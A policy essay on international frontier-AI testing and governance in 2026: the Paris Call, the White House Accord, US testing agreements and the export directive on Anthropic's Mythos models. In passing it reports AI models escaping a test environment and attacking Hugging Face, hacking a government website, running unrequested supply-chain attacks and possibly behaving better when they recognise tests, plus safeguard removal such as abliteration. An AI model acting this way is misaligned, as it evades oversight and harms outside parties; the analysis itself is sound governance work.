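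The Dutch list of nine governments is probably a mistake. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the same nine, France and eight others, as participants in the meeting but counts only six signatories, as do press reports from 10 November. Five of those six had already signed the Call for Control, so France was the only new government, and the companies were the more important addition.

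The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They gave priority to loss of control and to misuse for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also recognised the role the Network "can play" in making results comparable. Involving the Network is sensible because it already has experts who do this work, and it gives the signatories an indirect link to the US and Britain, which are members. But the signatories gave the Network no money, task or deadline.

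The parties agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could contain testing tools, risk assessments, and the methods and results of attempts to break safeguards. This would help a country with few testers and put little burden on anyone else. The standard format also matters because a score alone doesn't show how the testers set up the test.

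However, limiting the repository to "non-sensitive" material leaves a large gap. UK AISI published none of its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and it could withhold similar findings under the Paris Call. Some secrecy is necessary, but a repository without such findings would be least informative about the worst risks. Governments would need a confidential channel to share them, but the signatories promised only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

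Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but their promise to support independent evaluation is heavily qualified. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives outsiders little access now could continue to do so and still claim to comply. The Call for Control asked for mandatory testing before release and sufficient access, but neither phrase appears in the text that companies signed. This is some evidence for the worry that companies accept common requirements when those requirements are weak.

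Another clause has the signatories ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This adds nothing in a country whose authorities have no such standards.

Developers also committed to put in place ways to shut down model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". This is the most concrete promise in the declaration, and it covers models still in training, like the OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government website.

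But nobody outside the company can use the switch. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global para la regulación* points out that the signatories named no international authority that could order a suspension and did not settle how to stop a system spread across many servers. The words "within their control" also exclude open-weight models that people have already downloaded. For these models, developers only acknowledged the risk that users will remove the safeguards, including by abliteration, which alters a model so that it stops refusing requests.

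Governments also agreed to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, and they recognised the need to clarify who is responsible when a model causes large-scale damage, including across borders. The promise to whistleblowers could be as useful as some of the testing clauses, because a protected employee might reveal a danger that an outside tester with a few days' access would miss.

### Plans at the UN and the G20

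In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that could support a wider agreement, though neither tests models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other interested parties, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, on 21 September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*. Secretary-General Guterres asked experts from developers and safety institutes to engage with it.

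The panel is best suited to giving governments without their own testers an independent interpretation of the evidence. It could explain what a result such as UK AISI's Zero Energy test means for a country's banks. But it depends on what developers and institutes share, so it can't replace access to models. The US opposed the panel's appointment in the General Assembly, so privileged American help is unlikely.

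France also took the subject to the Security Council, at the meeting on 23 September where Amodei spoke. He proposed that states begin with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states see what frontier models can do and check each other's promises. The US and China are both permanent members of the Council. Its resolutions can bind states, but either country can veto them.

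Britain prefers the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. Stanciuc reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement there. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that, after the Paris meeting, his office said he intended to make AI a priority in the discussions and had offered UK AISI's expertise. Later that month he proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which independent experts would check how developers manage risk.

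Choosing the G20 makes sense because all six large countries missing from the first list of the Call for Control are members. The G20 is also easier to manage than the whole UN. But it works by consensus, so the US or China could weaken the text or block it. It also leaves out most countries, including some that signed the autumn texts, such as Kenya and Norway. The G20 is better for bringing in the countries that build the models, while the UN is better for giving affected countries a say.

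### Criticisms and replies

The wording of these texts is vague. Almost any government action could count as "reinforcing technical cooperation", as the Paris signatories promised, and "exploring" an institution requires only a discussion. Supporters can argue that vague wording lets reluctant governments join and that officials can settle the details later. The UK-US memorandum was also vague, but it led to joint tests within months.

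The reply is only partly convincing. The memorandum at least made two named institutes responsible for a specific task. The Paris Call makes "policy makers, researchers and developers" jointly responsible for the common framework, so if the framework never appears, no particular body has clearly failed. The French communiqué set no timetable either, according to Libnanews. Making the Network responsible and giving it a deadline would fix much of this without a treaty.

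Critics can also say that governments keep repeating themselves. The Paris Call lists the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting at Évian in June 2026, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control as groundwork. The history of thresholds supports the criticism. Ministers promised to work on them in May 2024, and in September 2026 the leaders who signed the Call for Control still referred to thresholds without specifying them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits.

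The French presidency said that the Paris Call brought together company commitments to an international, coordinated response for the first time, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This claim is hard to reconcile with the companies' commitments at Seoul. Repeating commitments still has some value, because each new text gives campaigners something to hold governments to. The promises on shutdown during training and on a public repository are also specific enough for outsiders to check. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' speeches at the UN but said that the situation required practical solutions.

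The absence of the United States and China is a more serious problem, because their companies build most frontier models. BetaKit doubted how effective the Paris Call could be without them. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign either. China promotes its own international AI organisation.

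American reluctance seems to be about the subject rather than the number of partners. On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, the US and nine other countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Five of those countries, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, are also members of the Network. By contrast, The Jakarta Post describes President Trump as strongly opposed to AI safety measures, so he might not have signed even a better-drafted text on testing.

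Supporters answer that a group can start without the US and still reach American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris. Their promises are useful, but the US government can still restrict what they share, as its export control decision in June showed. Even governments that favour cooperation may not want identical rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but said states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews. Common tests with different national rules would probably satisfy her, but they would give developers less of the uniformity they want.

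CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained of weak enforcement in the Paris Call, which is a political declaration with no penalties or binding deadlines. Diario Huarpe adds that companies resist giving independent evaluators deep access because it might expose weaknesses or sensitive data, so developers keep operational control of oversight for now.

A declaration without penalties is defensible as a first step. The Seoul agreement to link institutes had no penalties, and the institutes set up the Network six months later. That worked because the institutes wanted to cooperate and lost little by doing so. A developer that delays a profitable model or gives a critical evaluator access has much more to lose, so an agreement without penalties may fail with companies.

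The European Union is better evidence that many governments can agree on strong rules. Its 27 member states adopted the AI Act, whose testing requirements also bind American developers that offer their most capable models there. The EU could do this because it has a large market and institutions that can make and enforce law, which the signatories of the Paris Call, as a group, do not have. Yet no official EU representative took part in the Paris meeting, according to Al Bayan.

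## The case for company commitments under national oversight

Many of the companies that have to test their models under the EU's AI Act are American, and the US government would rather oversee them at home. It prefers an arrangement in which developers publicly promise to test their models and let outsiders check their work, and the government tests the most worrying models by agreement with their developers. Foreign governments have no formal role. Supporters argue that developers know their models best, that companies can revise promises as quickly as the technology changes, and that foreign testers would add delay and security risks. They also think a government should answer to its own voters rather than to an international body.

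A developer's staff know a model better than outside testers can, because they follow it throughout training, while outside testers typically get a nearly finished version for a short time. But knowing a model well doesn't guarantee control over it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of OpenAI's own testing, during which about 1,200 agents escaped from their isolated environment, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. A developer also has a financial reason not to find a serious problem just before a launch.

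The argument from speed has better evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The US government signed three new testing agreements in May and issued an executive order on testing in June. By contrast, governments still had no shared risk thresholds more than two years after promising at Seoul to work on them. But a government can also reverse its policies quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to share safety test results, and President Trump rescinded it shortly after taking office, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release*.

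Supporters of national oversight worry that reviews by several governments would delay releases. If five governments each wanted a month with a model, one after another, its release would slip by five months, and the developer could lose most of its lead over Chinese open-weight models. But governments can test at the same time, as Britain and the US did in 2024. Supporters also make a security argument similar to the one for two-country agreements, except that they would trust no foreign government. That seems too strict, since there is no public sign that Britain leaked anything from the joint tests.

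American voters can remove a president who handles AI badly, but they have no such power over an international institution. But it isn't clear that they want what the government is offering. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails. A model may also harm people in other countries just as much, and they can't vote in American elections.

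### Why the Trump administration rejects worldwide regulation

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. His case is partly economic. In the June executive order, reprinted in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), he attributes American leadership to the industry's talent and to the refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation".

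He also describes AI as a race with China that only one side can win. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said in September, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On this view, even a small delay to American companies could have serious consequences.

But rules that slowed both countries equally would leave the American lead intact. Anyone who rejects such rules to protect that lead must also argue that China would cheat or that nobody could check compliance. Both claims are plausible, but they are stronger objections to limits on development than to testing. The administration accepts up to a month of government testing before release, so it can't believe that any testing at all would lose the race. It has also kept testing models with Britain. It mainly objects to an international body having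 authority over American companies.

### What companies have promised about outside testing

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, made the same commitments that September. According to Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they promised to carry out internal and external testing before releasing a product and to share information about risks. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented this as something companies could do immediately while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action".

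The 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024 were more international, and included Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. They agreed to assess risks before deployment, but to consider evaluations by independent experts or their home governments only "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how outsiders take part in the assessment, "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders take part. But they went further than testing by promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

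Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, reproduces the text, in which the signatories describe four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
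2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The outside auditor in the third layer examines the company's controls and does not have to test the model itself. The auditor could therefore find that a company's monitoring works as intended even if the company monitors for the wrong things. The accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments in this respect, though it has the advantage of covering training.

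| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 by September | 16 at launch | 6 |
| What outsiders examine | Products | Risks of the model, "as appropriate" | The company's controls |
| Outside check before release | Yes | As appropriate | Not specified |
| Promise to stop if risks are too high | No | Yes, by the company's own thresholds | No |

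The accord's wording is also weak. Its signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the US for security risks. The agreements CFIUS negotiates with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The former official says any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The companies used the firmer "will" for only one of their own actions, meeting regularly to establish standards and best practices.

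This criticism is mostly right but slightly overstated. In their last sentence, the signatories also declared that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", meaning the controls and audits. That is a promise, but it has no deadline, and nobody agreed to show the auditors' reports to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Companies can therefore adapt their methods quickly, as supporters want, but outsiders will struggle to compare the results.

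Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves questions unanswered. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the commitments don't appear to go much further than existing ones. Both assessments can be right, because companies can easily sign a promise they already mostly keep. thezvi expects the companies to follow the accord for roughly this reason, but warns that a board committee is useful only if it is informed and acts. OpenAI already had such a committee at the time of the Hugging Face attack.

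The accord probably changes the most for companies that had promised less. Meta, xAI and Nvidia had opposed a standards group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning, according to thezvi, but they signed the accord, which promises outside audits. The heads of other large companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

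The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. AI Central argues in *Incumbent Advantage* that the signatories would then have written rules they already satisfy, while smaller competitors would have to pay for new teams and audits. The concern about cost is fair, but it is a reason to exempt small developers or help them pay rather than to leave large ones unaudited.

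### Regular meetings between competitors

The six companies compete with each other, so their promise to meet regularly raises an antitrust problem. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits competitors from combining to restrain trade. An agreement on how to measure hacking ability is probably fairly safe, but an agreement not to release any model above a certain score is riskier because it could keep products off the market. AI Central points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set such a threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it.

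Companies have had little official guidance on which collaborations with competitors antitrust law allows. The Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on such collaborations in December 2024. The Trump administration asked for comments on new ones in early 2026 but had not issued them when AI Central wrote. Holland & Knight find that existing statutes only partly protect agreements to slow development.

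Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants companies to coordinate the pace of development, and has said the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. The accord may partly serve as such a waiver. thezvi calls its line about regular meetings close to a waiver in practice, since the administration is unlikely to prosecute companies for meetings the president endorsed. He acknowledges that it isn't a formal waiver and that the authorities could still sue.

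Private plaintiffs can also sue, regardless of the White House's position. The Center for AI Safety reports that one lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. The companies could lower the legal risk by discussing test methods openly and not discussing release dates, but then they would get less of the coordination that Amodei wants.

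### CAISI's agreements with developers

The accord gives the government no part in testing models. CAISI, the government's testing body, gets access to them through separate agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. The two agreements made possible the joint tests with Britain later that year.

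The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI follow the same model. The Star reports that officials told AFP they had renegotiated the Biden-era partnerships under Trump. The new agreements also cover research on the models' capabilities and security. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls them a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. AFP names Mythos as the immediate cause.

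This history is probably the best evidence for voluntary arrangements. Trump abolished Biden's requirement to share test results, but the voluntary agreements continued, and their number grew from two to five. Companies had reasons to keep them, such as free help from government experts and good relations with Washington. But the expansion came only after a model had alarmed officials, so it doesn't show that companies and governments will arrange testing before something alarms them.

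### The voluntary review of up to 30 days

The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for government testing, run by intelligence and security agencies. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers.

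*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes how the review works. A developer talks to the government about whether a model still in development might qualify, and the NSA decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access, and selected "trusted partners" also get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the process.

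The review is therefore narrower than CAISI's testing. Since the threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify. A classified benchmark also makes it harder for allies to check or reuse the results, even if US officials want to share them.

Reports differ on when the 30-day period ends. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that companies would submit models up to 30 days before public release. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, the 30 days come before release to other trusted partners, in which case the public might wait longer. Either way, the period is much shorter than the 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump called off signing a draft in May, after what Lennett describes as an overnight pressure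 campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

A month is enough to run existing tests but not to build a hard new one, so American testers would need to have their tests ready before a model arrived, and to have enough staff and computing power to run them in that time.

The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence or clearance, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US drug regulator. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary only "in form", because it sets up classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period.

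Companies may find it hard to refuse the government. Later in June, while the government was restricting two Anthropic models through export controls, OpenAI limited the launch of three GPT-5.6 models after talking to officials. OpenAI said it did not want government access reviews to become the long-term default, according to Nextgov. Its decision was legally voluntary, but OpenAI could see what the government might do to a company it disagreed with.

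When Trump signed the order, Londoño welcomed it as "a step in the right direction" but thought the criteria for choosing models and trusted partners were too vague, according to WTOP News' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). He worried that the government could use them against companies in conflict with the administration. This concern was realistic because Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

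Publishing the criteria would have helped. *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August, but had no plan to release the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports discontent among smaller developers. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but there is much less reason to hide how a company enters the review or how long the review lasts.

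### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed embedding independent evaluators in frontier AI companies. The evaluators would have continuing access, like that of employees, to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Holland & Knight name METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as the kind of organisation he had in mind. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic and OpenAI both said that month they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access".

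An embedded evaluator could watch the model during training, read internal reports and notice if staff had ignored a warning, unlike a government tester who arrives shortly before release. Such access would be especially useful against accidents like the Hugging Face attack, in which most of the agents ran on an internal research model.

Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers, which a private evaluator may lack. They answer to the government, while an embedded evaluator works under an agreement with the company it is judging. The company might choose a lenient evaluator or end the arrangement after a critical report.

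The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, and that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator.

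The fee is a more serious concern than Karnofsky's indirect connection to METR, because a firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has an obvious reason to keep that client happy. If the report is right, the fee is also 20 times CAISI's annual allocation, so the private evaluator could have far more staff than the public one. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors have legal duties and their own regulators. AI evaluators would need something similar, and Amodei himself wants the government to formalise their role.

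Developers could also test each other, since they have the expertise and computing power. The Center for AI Safety, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Competitors have good reason to look hard for faults, but they also have reason to exaggerate them, and few companies would show a competitor an unreleased model.

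The Trump administration was slow to accept outside evaluators. According to Eastland, its officials distrusted them partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Trump endorsed outside audits when he signed the accord, but left each company to choose its auditor and decide how much to show them. A foreign government that wanted the auditor's findings would have to ask the company.

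## Who can test unreleased models, and who can withdraw access

A foreign government that wants to test an unreleased American model also has to ask the company. UK AISI has no legal power to demand access, and in 2026 it became clear that the US government could stop a developer from sharing a model. Supporters of two-country agreements think a close partner can still rely on its access, while critics think access lasts only as long as the developer and its home government allow it. That year is a reasonable test of both views, because Britain tested several of the most capable models before release, missed at least one, and then announced that it had secured access again.

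### From Mythos Preview to the June directive

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but held it back from general release because it was so good at hacking. Selected companies and agencies got access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in their own systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). UK AISI also had access from the April launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

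In June Anthropic followed it with Mythos 5 and a public version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The US government had also tested Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic said that officials had approved the model's release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

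On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it had no easy way to comply otherwise. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Officials also believed that someone had found a way around the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from identifying software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

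The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law, invoking a power it had never used, according to an expert whom Freifeld and Shepardson cite. Other experts doubted that the power applied, since customers use these models remotely and the export regulations don't cover remote access. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's undersecretary for export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and hadn't needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

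A single department, the one that houses UK AISI's American partner, CAISI, could therefore cut off every ally's access within a day. Four days later, the British minister who spoke in the Lords could say only that her government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation. The 2024 memorandum between the two countries did not give Britain a say in the decision.

On 26 June the US let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Britain's access now depended partly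 on a deal between Anthropic and the US government, to which Britain was not a party.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved American organisations only. According to ITPro, this was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of its testing before release. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. UK AISI gave a milder account in a letter, writing that no organisation outside the US had access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Both accounts fit the same facts but suggest different causes. If Anthropic had excluded only UK AISI, the problem would lie in its relationship with that tester, whereas excluding every organisation outside the US suggests that the US government was involved.

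On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) had named the same office in June, when it reported that officials wanted OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico had two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) notes that an unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

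The request very probably happened. People in both governments described it, and the British government's public statement did not deny it, saying only that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies. But the senior official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to Mythos 5, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had gone first each time.

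The evidence that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Some British officials suspected an American request in early September but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises a Financial Times report. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later presented the connection as fact. Anthropic declined to comment. In its launch announcement, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners, which suggests the government had some part in deciding who got the model.

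### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* explains that developers could then share models with Britain without going against the administration's wishes. They were not required to do so. Spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

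The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He spoke of working to "retain" access, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. So Narayan confirmed that UK AISI had access in October, but not that the US had withdrawn it in September.

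His example, a test of Gemini 4 Argon, also doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing, because Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. The Zero Energy results that UK AISI published in December are better evidence for OpenAI, because UK AISI had run GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do. For Anthropic, Narayan offered only a general assurance.

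The length of the interruption is uncertain. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. If the American request was already the reason for the decision on Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days, longer than the US review period of up to 30 days.

### What other governments received

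The European Union did worse than Britain in June. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos early that month after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it days later because of the export directive. In early July, Chatham House presumed that the EU would regain access, but Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 beyond American organisations.

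It isn't clear what kind of access the EU would have had. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes access for governments that want to assess a model, for independent evaluators, and for companies and researchers who want to defend their own systems. A bank that uses Mythos to find holes in its network learns little about whether the model would help a terrorist. Access for defenders would therefore not have given the EU what UK AISI had.

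The EU has a legal power to demand access to models for evaluation, which Britain lacks. RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. This may partly explain why UK AISI, which can't punish anyone, saw Mythos 5 before launch. A tester without legal powers is less threatening to developers, but it can't compel them to give access if they stop offering it.

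South Korea's safety institute wanted at least advance warning. Its head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said in July that the American restrictions had unsettled national institutes. Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for relevant information from the US government before it took similar action again. The G7 countries discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" at their June summit in Évian, but according to RUSI the leaders' meeting with the companies there was inconclusive.

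Before the directive, Britain had much better access to models than other governments. In September it had no advantage over them, because nobody outside the US had Mythos 5.1, and its close relationship with Washington did not protect its access.

### What Britain learned from early access

Mythos Preview was never released to the public, so UK AISI's tests of it show what a government would miss without access. In May 2026, the institute reported testing a newer version on two simulated networks. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the model completed the first network in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. It outperformed the version from a month earlier. A tester who received the model only once, at launch, would have underestimated it by May, so continuing access is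 much more useful than one-time access.

The institute also estimated that models' performance on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both above the faster trend, but UK AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions. To make the models comparable, it limited each task to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It allowed up to 100 million in other experiments, so the estimates are a more reliable guide to the trend than to the models' absolute ability.

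The September report on GPT-6 Astra covered the model's behaviour as well as its skill. UK AISI tested the model before release, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. In a full simulation, the model attacked targets outside the scope of its task through their software suppliers, without being asked to. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that it completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages apply only to the unfiltered model in that simulation. The filters might have prevented a tester with only the public version from seeing this behaviour.

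Outside testers can also disagree with the developer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, the improvement might disappear outside the test. Customers who heard only from the developer would not know that the explanation was disputed.

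Early access also gave the British government time to act. The minister told the Lords that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on the risks, particularly those from Mythos. However, early access did not give Britain control. A peer in the same debate said that UK AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including some that could extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed the tests but did not address that claim. If the peer was right, the value of the access depended on how much Anthropic fixed before the launch, which outsiders can't see.

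RUSI warns that access before release does not in itself make testing good. Developers admit that many of their own evaluations use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and a tester who runs similar tests on an unreleased model will have the same problem. Still, all of the findings above required either a model that the public couldn't use or a version without its filters, so UK AISI's methods would have been much less useful without the companies' cooperation.

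### The security argument for letting Washington decide

The US government has a sensible reason to want first access to a model that can find unknown software flaws, because American power stations and government networks may have those flaws. The senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) also treats outside evaluators' access as a security risk, the size of which depends on the kind of access. Some safety tests in 2026 affected systems outside the test environment, which is another reason to limit how many organisations run models without safeguards.

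This is a good argument for testing in the US first, but a weaker one for excluding Britain until after release, because UK AISI could test the model between the American review and the launch. Chatham House argues that excluding allied institutes weakens the evidence and the trusted cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis.

The June directive is harder to defend on security grounds, since it covered allies and Anthropic's own staff as well as adversaries. The administration argued that Anthropic had left it little choice. David Sacks said that the company had prioritized keeping its consumer product on sale over fixing the bypass, and that officials had acted reluctantly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open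 letter.

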